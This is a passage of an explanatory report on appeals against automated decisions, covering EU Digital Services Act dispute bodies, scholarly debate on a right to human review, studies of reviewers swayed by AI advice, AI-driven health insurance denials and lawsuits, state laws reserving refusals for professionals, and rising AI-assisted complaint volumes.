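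2. She complains to the platform free of charge, which she can do for at least six months. The platform must reverse its decision if her complaint shows that the review broke no law or rule.
3. She takes the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.
4. She can go to court at any point.

She may also skip the internal complaint and go directly to an outside body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven of these in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. People who reported someone else's post can use the same route if the platform left it up.

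What the human has to do at the second stage is less clear. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff". An essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this seems to let staff supervise the process at a high level without examining every complaint. On that reading, software could reject Ana's complaint as long as employees monitored the software. One of the Act's recitals suggests otherwise, because it calls for human review where platforms use automated means.

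The stricter reading could also require enormous amounts of labour, according to the essay. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies the largest platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million internal complaints with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 3.8 million hours, or the work of roughly 4,200 full-time employees for half a year. That would be expensive but possible for companies the size of TikTok, Meta and Google.

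### How often platforms lose

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's figure for late 2025 is higher, at 39.1%. It includes partial reversals and excludes Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

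Few users take their case to an outside body. The platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Two of the busier bodies are Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin and User Rights in Berlin. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The User Rights figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, who work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software.

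| Who decided | Period | Decisions | Against the platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms (European Commission) | First two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Largest platforms (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| All outside bodies (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

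The outside bodies' high totals are misleading because they include decisions made without a substantive review. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 cases. A reviewer looked at the content and disagreed with the platform in only 17% of all its decisions. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive review. When it expected platforms to supply restricted content, it had to make 66% of its decisions without the information it needed.

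Default wins were most common among people whose accounts had been suspended. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150, and it agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of those. Everyone else could get only a procedural decision, and frustrated users write to the centre every week.

A win also has little effect if the platform ignores it. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. They also report that 69% of complainants got what they wanted from TikTok, compared with fewer than 7% from Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

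The centre took 65 days on average, but some users wait much longer. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites research by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The research found that proceedings often had no decision after 90 or even 180 days. Only 7.2% of the internal complaints in HateAid's project succeeded in 2025, down from 24% a year earlier.

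Arimont also asked how the Commission enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions. In a written answer that MLex (2026) reported in February, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission actively monitors whether platforms meet their redress duties. Checking whether a platform has a complaint system is much easier than checking whether a person read a particular complaint.

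### Why a reversal rate proves so little

Suppose 100 people complain and 40 of them are right. A careful reviewer who reverses those 40 decisions has the same 40% reversal rate as a careless one who reverses 40 at random, but the random reversals help, on average, 16 people who were right and 24 who were wrong.

The reversal rate also depends on how bad the original decisions were. Maynard reports that the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. SHEIN's high rate could reflect excellent reviewers or a crude filter that removes far too much, and YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes or that it upholds them when users complain. Reversal rates for American health insurance appeals are hard to interpret for the same reason.

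Even a correct reversal doesn't have to come from a person, since a platform could run a slower, better model on each complaint and have staff supervise the results. The published totals don't separate complaints that a person read from those that software decided. New information can also change the outcome, whether a person or software reviews the complaint.

Until now, reviewers of Facebook and Instagram appeals have received little new information. The Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that users couldn't explain their appeals or provide evidence. Ana could have complained about her deleted review but not attached a screenshot of the booking page. Meta must now add a text box and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026), and it has four months from 30 November 2026 to do so.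 Ströbele Romero points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements", 2026) that Meta's commitments don't solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

The outside bodies' reviews are better evidence, since the people who examined the content had no stake in the platform's first decision and often disagreed with it. But users choose which disputes to send, and some campaign groups send hundreds that they expect to win. No platform seems to have published a comparison of how people and software decide the same complaints.

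### Huq's argument against a right to a human

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four reasons for such a right and rejects each. He writes mostly about governments that use machine learning in areas such as bail and welfare.

The most obvious reason for a right to a human is that people might decide more accurately, though Huq replies that this isn't true in general. Where there is plenty of data and a clear outcome to predict, machines often do as well as people or better, so the right could produce more errors. Ana's case is different because her bot isn't predicting anything. The problem is a record that may be wrong, which either a person or a better-equipped bot could check.

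People also want to take part in decisions about themselves and to hear reasons. Huq points out that human officials often deny people a hearing, and that the reasons they give may not be the real ones. His argument is fairly persuasive for a refund, since Ana would gain more from an automated message that named the disputed database field than from a sympathetic phone call that left it out.

A loan officer who relies on experience generalises from past customers, as software does, and software can take more of an applicant's details into account. So another common complaint about machines, that they judge people as members of a group instead of as individuals, also applies to human decision makers.

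The last reason is that automated decisions can harm people other than the one being judged. A policing tool might keep sending officers to the same neighbourhood because earlier patrols made more arrests there. One resident's successful appeal would leave the patrols unchanged, so it makes sense that Huq doesn't think this kind of harm supports an individual right to a human decision maker.

Huq would usually prefer a legally enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 20% of the refund claims that it scores as 20% likely to be fraudulent should turn out to be so. This right would require companies to test and repair their systems, which would help even customers who never complain.

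This would be valuable, but people would still need appeals. A bot that wrongly refuses 1% of a million claims leaves 10,000 people without their money. However, Huq's argument gives them no reason to insist on a human reviewer if a better system could hear the appeal.

### Green's evidence on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a different argument against the right to a human decision maker. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. People often accept an algorithm's mistakes and override it when it is right.

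Some of the evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, in which participants recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and the scores raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

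Green also argues that nominal human oversight does harm because it lets an agency defend a bad algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Green's evidence applies most directly to employees who watch a stream of automated decisions and are supposed to notice the bad ones. In an appeal, someone who knows the case has already pointed to a particular mistake. It's much easier to check whether a web page said "free cancellation" than to guess which of 1,000 refusals is wrong. His findings are therefore a strong argument against having a clerk approve every refusal, but a weaker one against reopening the cases that customers dispute.

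### Discretion, accountability and dignity

People can also make exceptions that no rule provides for. If Ana had cancelled because her father had died that morning, the bot would have been right that her rate was non-refundable, but a decent hotel manager might have refunded her anyway. The bot's refusal would not count as an error in a calibration test or an accuracy score.

But employees who can make exceptions may favor customers who are articulate or remind them of themselves. A company can also give its bot some discretion, such as letting it waive fees up to a limit. The argument for a human is therefore strongest in unusual cases, where nobody could have written the exception in advance.

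Accountability is a less convincing reason. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several jobs that lawmakers give to people in automated systems, including correcting errors, justifying decisions and taking the blame. A person who is good at one may be useless for another. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A call centre employee who signs refusals she can't change is in that position. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though no employee had made the decision.

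The argument from dignity doesn't depend on human reviewers producing better results. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be liable to be judged. Software can't meet that condition because, unlike a juror, it could never be a defendant. This is a serious reason to keep people in charge of criminal sentences, but it has much less force for a hotel refund, especially when the customer uses software to argue the claim.

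### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Green's concern still applies to newer AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy.

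Incorrect AI recommendations can mislead experts too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases after 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct AI recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the study doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone.

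The most worrying result for appeals is that people can adopt an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Participants working alone or with a neutral AI selected applicants of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. A company therefore couldn't prevent this just by hiring reviewers who show no bias on their own.

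The design of the task also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In a 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations. Requiring people to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A hotel site could accidentally make its reviewers more likely to uphold wrong refusals if confirming a refusal took one click and reversing it required a form and a manager's signature.

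None of these studies tested employees who handle customers' appeals. A customer's objection might make these employees more alert, or it might have little effect if they have learned that most customers who complain are wrong.

### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs the authority to change the result. The Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's employees had too little influence. The bodies under Article 21 can give well-reasoned decisions, but Meta mostly doesn't follow them. The hotel site's reviewer would need the power to pay Ana, though a company worried about fraud could cap the amount.

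The reviewer also needs enough time. A reviewer who must close 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. That may be enough to compare one page with one record, but not to read weeks of messages between two AI systems. Software can save time by putting the disputed fact and the evidence at the top of the file, as long as the reviewer can open the originals. Reversing a decision should take no more work than confirming it.

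Europe's system fails most often at getting the file to the reviewer. In Ana's case, the reviewer would need the booking page as it appeared when she paid, the site's record, the exchange between the bot and her agent, and anything she wanted to add. The hotel site holds most of this and may not want to produce it. A default decision could give it a reason to do so, but only if ignoring the decision had consequences. Platforms that ignore a default ruling mostly lose only the fee, which they would have paid anyway. If the site had to pay Ana whenever it failed to produce the page within 30 days, it would soon keep better records.

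Finally, the reviewer must be independent of both the bot's answer and the colleagues who wrote the refund rule. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think before accepting it, for example by having them decide for themselves first, though they liked these designs less. The hotel site could show its reviewer the evidence and ask for a provisional answer before revealing what the bot had decided and why. The reviewer could then still use the bot's reasoning to catch anything they had missed.

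An outside body is more independent than a company's own staff. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, stresses that bodies under Article 21 must be "impartial and independent". But they also have to earn money, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that the current fees reward them for the number of cases they handle instead of the quality of their decisions. Like a company's own staff, bodies paid per case have a reason to work quickly.

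A company or regulator could test reviewers by adding some refusals known to be wrong and some known to be right to their normal queue. If reviewers overturned 90 of 100 wrong refusals and upheld nearly all the correct ones, customers would have good reason to trust them, but if they overturned only ten of the wrong ones, asking for a human would rarely help.

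## Health insurance refusals and appeals written by AI

American health insurers refuse tens of millions of claims a year with the help of software, and patients have begun to use AI to write their appeals. Several states require a doctor or another licensed professional to make certain refusals. No such rule covers Ana's hotel room, but health insurance is the best place to see what a legal right to a human decision does once both sides have AI.

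### From a doctor's request to an outside review

Ruth, an invented patient in California, has back pain, and her doctor wants her to have an MRI scan. Her insurer may require *prior authorization*, which means that it must approve the scan before she has it. The process usually runs like this:

1. The doctor's office sends the insurer codes for the diagnosis and the scan, often with medical notes.
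2. Software checks whether Ruth's plan covers the scan and whether her case meets the insurer's medical criteria.
3. If it does, the software can approve the request immediately. If not, a nurse or doctor who works for the insurer should look at it.

After the scan, the doctor's office sends a claim for payment. Software checks the claim for missing codes, duplicates and services outside the plan, and the insurer can refuse to pay at this point too. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing claims concerned *medical necessity*, meaning whether the patient needed the treatment. Another 25% were administrative, and 36% fell under "other".

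If the insurer refuses the scan, Ruth can appeal to the company. Federal rules for most private plans give her 180 days, and the person who decides the appeal can't be the one who refused her or that person's subordinate. If she loses, she can take a refusal based on medical judgement to an outside reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. California calls its version Independent Medical Review. In Europe, by contrast, Meta isn't bound by an outside body's decision in a user's favour.

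Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. If the insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask.

### How few patients appeal

The table compares KFF's latest figures. The 2025 rows come from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) and cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. The 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Marketplace plans are plans people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, and Medicaid covers people with low incomes.

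| Type of plan and request | Year | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals the patient lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketplace, claims after treatment | 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 66% |
| Marketplace, prior authorization | 2025 | 18% | Not reported | 57% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization | 2025 | 14% | Not reported | 53% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 33% |
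| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 19% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows don't show that refusals jumped, because KFF weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's number of members. This gives more influence to UnitedHealth, a very large insurer that gets few requests per member but refuses an unusually large share of them.

Marketplace insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals to their insurers. Insurers upheld 66% of those by KFF's calculation, or 63% based on the published counts. At least 5,881 cases went to an outside reviewer, roughly one for every 14,500 refusals. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

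The appeal rate understates how often patients and their doctors challenge refusals. In a Commonwealth Fund survey cited by HealthWell Foundation (2026), a little over half of the people who had been refused coverage said that neither they nor their doctor had challenged the refusal, so many had. A phone call or a corrected claim may resolve a refusal without a formal appeal, and KFF doesn't count a claim as refused if the insurer paid it after the doctor resubmitted it.

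In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of 4.1 million refusals in 2024, and insurers at least partly reversed about 380,000 (81%) of those. Nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million refusals would have been reversed on appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor supplies a missing document, so applying the 81% rate to people who didn't appeal would be a mistake.

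KFF reports that federal inspectors have suggested automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider their refusals more carefully. That is plausible, since patients win 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals but less than half of appeals in Medicaid and marketplace plans. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% of the refusals its Medicaid patients appealed, without automatic outside review, so something else must matter too.

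### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the treatment on a claim matches a diagnosis for which the insurer will pay. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 requests in two months, spending 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to one of them, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

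That lawsuit began in California in July 2023. The patients allege that doctors rejected claims in batches without opening anyone's file, although Cigna's plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that when a plan requires a medical director's decision, an algorithm can't decide instead, even if "a medical director pushes the button".

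The judge interpreted the plan at an early stage of the case, when a court assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. No court has found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, or that Cigna owed any of these patients money.

A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a particular letter, and that Cigna had sent no such letter to three of the six patients. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so they lost their claims about PxDx. A letter to another patient had mentioned PxDx years before he sued, so he was too late for part of his case. Patients can't see how an insurer reached a refusal, and the few who find out may not realise that they need to act on it.

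The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duties to patients and violated California's unfair competition law. In a *Joint Stipulation* filed in August 2026, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can become a class action. Trial was then set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

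### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

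The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth let a tool called nH Predict overrule doctors. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. According to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, and employees who missed the target risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If the documents mean what they appear to, it hardly matters whether a person signed each refusal, because that person had a strong reason to agree with the software.

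News reports often give nH Predict a "90% error rate". This figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that only 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, if 100,000 patients were refused, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. The appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 100%.

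The judge allowed the plaintiffs to pursue their contract claims because UnitedHealth had stated in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce records on how nH Predict works, how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved, and what its internal AI review board knew, but not the tool's source code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, in which Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing alone doesn't prove that the tool caused the increase.

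Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

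Refusal rates for skilled nursing care vary widely between insurers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that federal inspectors examined requests for skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. The organisations refused 12% overall, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Their patients may differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain that range.

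### State laws that reserve refusals for professionals

The contract claims against UnitedHealth, and much of the case against Cigna, depend on promises in the insurers' own documents. An insurer that wanted to avoid such lawsuits could remove those promises, unless a law required a professional to decide anyway.

California law already barred anyone except a licensed doctor or another competent health professional from refusing care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly extended the rule to AI, so software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still use software in the review, but it can't rely only on data about groups of patients. The law doesn't stop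 software from approving a request by itself.

If Ruth's insurer decides that she doesn't need the scan, a professional must therefore have considered her case, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum time. It also doesn't require a professional to look at a claim that software refused over a missing code, and administrative refusals are far more common than medical ones, at least in the plans KFF studied. The law generally doesn't cover workers whose employers pay for their health care directly instead of buying insurance, because federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance rules. KFF notes that such plans cover most insured Americans under 65.

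Patients in other plans may be able to enforce the rule themselves. In the Cigna case, Drozd held that federal law doesn't block California's older requirement of a licensed professional, and that patients can rely on it in a claim under the unfair competition law. He reasoned in part that the requirement makes insurers likely to pay more claims, but this is an assumption, because his only evidence was the patients' allegation that PxDx saved Cigna money.

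Four other states passed related laws in 2025:

- **Texas** forbids insurers' reviewers to let an automated system make a refusal, wholly or partly (since September 2025).
- **Maryland** has rules close to California's (since October 2025).
- **Nebraska** says that AI can't be the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary (since January 2026).
- **Arizona** requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement (since July 2026).

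Nebraska's wording has the same weakness as the GDPR's "solely automated" test, since an insurer could argue that a doctor's quick confirmation was a second basis for the refusal. Arizona's wording comes closest to requiring human review. All these laws face some political risk. The Trump administration holds that state laws regulating AI should not apply, KFF reports, and Congress has passed no law on the subject.

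### Tools that write appeals

Counterforce Health, based in North Carolina, writes appeals for free. A patient uploads the insurer's refusal letter, her policy and any supporting documents, such as a doctor's letter, and the AI drafts an appeal that she can download and send, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025) explains that the tool searches the policy for the patient's best argument, which can save her hours.

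Claimable charges about $50 per case. It restricts its software to selected medical studies, insurance law, earlier appeals and clinical policies so that the software doesn't invent facts. It can therefore handle only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Fight Health Insurance, an open-source project started by the software engineer Holden Karau, also drafts appeals from a patient's refusal letter.

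These tools do less than Ana's agent. The patient can read the letter before it goes out and normally sends it herself, so an insurer has less reason to doubt that the appeal is hers. She can also correct a false statement, which the user in the Vals AI test could not do.

Joani Reisen had taken Concerta for ADHD for more than ten years when her insurer stopped covering it, calling it "experimental". She lost two appeals despite her doctors' support, then won with a letter from Counterforce, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). The AI's help may well have made the difference, though a third appeal sometimes succeeds without it.

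All the published success rates come from the tools' makers:

| Tool | Success rate reported by its maker | When or for which cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterforce | Over 50%, against 40% for appeals in general | May 2025 |
| Counterforce | 70% | "Thousands of denials" |
| Claimable | 80% | Pilot before its 2024 launch |
| Claimable | About 75% | More recent users |

The 70% figure comes from *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*, a page by CareYaya, another company of Counterforce's founder, Neal Shah. HIT Consultant (2024) reported Claimable's pilot. Fight Health Insurance doesn't seem to have published a comparable rate, and the closest thing to a count of appeals produced by any of the three is "thousands."

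These percentages mean little without knowing how the same patients would have done with ordinary letters. In KFF's figures, patients won between 34% and 81% of their appeals, depending on the type of plan and request. A 70% success rate would be excellent for marketplace claims but unremarkable for Medicare Advantage, where patients won 81% of their appeals in 2024 and 67% in 2025. Shah put the success rate of appeals in general at 40% in May 2025, but in February 2026 he told HealthWell Foundation that it was as high as 75%, above his tool's 70%. Claimable also has an advantage because it accepts only conditions for which it has prepared arguments.

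Shah has also said that Counterforce's AI never makes up information, a "0% hallucination rate", according to CityView. Nobody outside the company seems to have tested this, but the letters cite their sources, so a patient or an insurer's reviewer can check them.

### No evidence yet of an effect on insurers

If AI makes appeals easier, insurers could refuse less often, because more of their mistakes would be appealed. Patients could also wait longer for decisions, or insurers could use AI to reject the appeals. So far, there is no good evidence for any of these effects.

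The available data mostly end too early to show how AI-written appeals have affected refusals. Claimable launched in October 2024 and Counterforce attracted attention in 2025, but KFF's latest counts of appeals are for 2024. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that patients appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, before either tool was available, then slipped to 11.5% in 2024. In the marketplace, patients appealed about 1% of refusals or fewer in both 2023 and 2024. Insurers upheld their refusals in 66% of marketplace appeals in 2024. This figure can't safely be compared with the 56% KFF originally reported for 2023 to judge whether insurers have become tougher, because the government later corrected the 2023 data, according to an editorial note in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025).

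The 2025 figures on prior authorization don't help much either. Insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number they received, so the figures wouldn't show even a tenfold increase in appeals. The typical first decision, not counting any appeal, took about a day, far below the legal limit of two weeks. KFF thinks this partly reflects insurers' growing use of technology.

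Researchers could run a better, fairly simple test by giving an AI tool to a random half of a group of patients who had already decided to appeal, then comparing how many in each half won and how long they waited. To learn whether insurers change their first decisions, researchers would also need each company's counts of refusals and appeals from before and after the tools became common.

### What a refund claim could borrow

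The most useful idea in SB 1120 for Ana is that software may approve claims but not refuse them. Having a person review every refund refusal would be expensive, since many claims are hopeless and quite a few are dishonest. For small sums, the rule could apply only to refusals that the customer disputes with evidence. Ana could propose the same limit under Article 22.

It would also need to cover more than SB 1120 does. The California law lets software make refusals that an insurer classifies as a matter of records, such as those over a missing code, and the site would classify Ana's refusal the same way.

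A refusal letter would help Ana too. An appeal tool works well partly because the patient can give it the insurer's reason and the policy, then look for a conflict between them. Ana's agent would need the hotel site's reason and policy.

Other features of the medical system would be harder to copy. Ruth has a doctor who knows her case and will often write in her support, while Ana has only a screenshot. The insurer's reviewer could lose a professional licence, but the person who refuses a refund doesn't need one. Outside review is also easier to justify for a $20,000 course of treatment than for a hotel room. If an independent reviewer charged the site 300 euros per case, the site would save money by paying Ana's 400 euros whenever it thought she had a good chance of winning. But it would also have to pay the reviewer for every weak claim that an agent pursued.

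## What happens when escalating a dispute costs almost nothing

The effort of writing a complaint has kept people from pursuing weak claims, along with many good ones. AI removes most of that effort. Complaint bodies in several countries now report more complaints, longer ones, or both, though it's hard to tell how much of the increase AI has caused.

### 6.6 million complaints in the United States

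The steepest rise is at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards complaints about financial companies to those companies for a response. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the CFPB received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. The agency says language models and AI agents help "bad actors" flood the system, but it doesn't estimate how many complaints these tools wrote.

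Credit reports, which lenders use to judge borrowers, accounted for 88% of the 2025 complaints, and there are other reasons for a surge in that market. In a separate statement, the CFPB also names credit repair firms, influencers who urge their followers to complain, and businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate entries. Some of these groups probably use AI too, so the causes overlap.

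*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in 687,241 CFPB complaints came from AI. Its method flagged 1.5% of the text from before ChatGPT existed, which must have been false alarms. The share reached 15.3% by August 2023 but only 17.7% a year later. If the 17.7% share applied to all complaints in 2024, AI would have written about 564,000 of them. Total complaints rose by 1.53 million that year, so AI could account for at most 37% of the rise, even if it had written none in 2023.

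That estimate could be too low because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, text from newer models is harder to detect. It could also be too high. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarises a study of over 820,000 CFPB complaints in which Shin and Kim put the AI-assisted share at about 5%. Neither estimate covers 2025, when complaints doubled again.

It's also unclear how many of the complaints are spurious. Companies returned about 469,800 of them as suspected fraud in 2025, or 8% of those the CFPB forwarded. But a single credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns, which suggests it applies the label far more freely than its competitors. The three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with some non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This suggests that at least some of the complaints were valid, although companies have used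 different definitions of relief, and a bureau may sometimes delete a disputed entry because checking it would take longer.

### Fewer claims firms and more consumers in Britain

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service decides disputes between financial firms and their customers, who pay nothing. Its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* shows that new complaints fell from 305,700 in the year to March 2025 to 214,600 the following year. AI use rose over the same period.

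Claims firms, which bring cases for customers and keep a share of any money they win, accounted for a large part of the earlier surge. Since April 2025, they have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service reported that professional representatives brought about 37,100 cases between July and September 2024 and 4,300 in the same months of 2025. A regulator's pause on car finance complaints also contributed to the fall.

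Customers are bringing more cases themselves, though the total doesn't show it. The table uses the Financial Ombudsman Service's latest quarterly figures, with the last row calculated by subtraction. Representatives include friends and family.

| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 68,000 | 53,600 | −21% |
| Through representatives | 30,800 | 5,500 | −82% |
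| Directly from customers | 37,200 | 48,100 | +29% |

AI may have contributed to that 29%, but travel disruption and fraud did too, and some of these customers would probably have used a claims firm before the charge.

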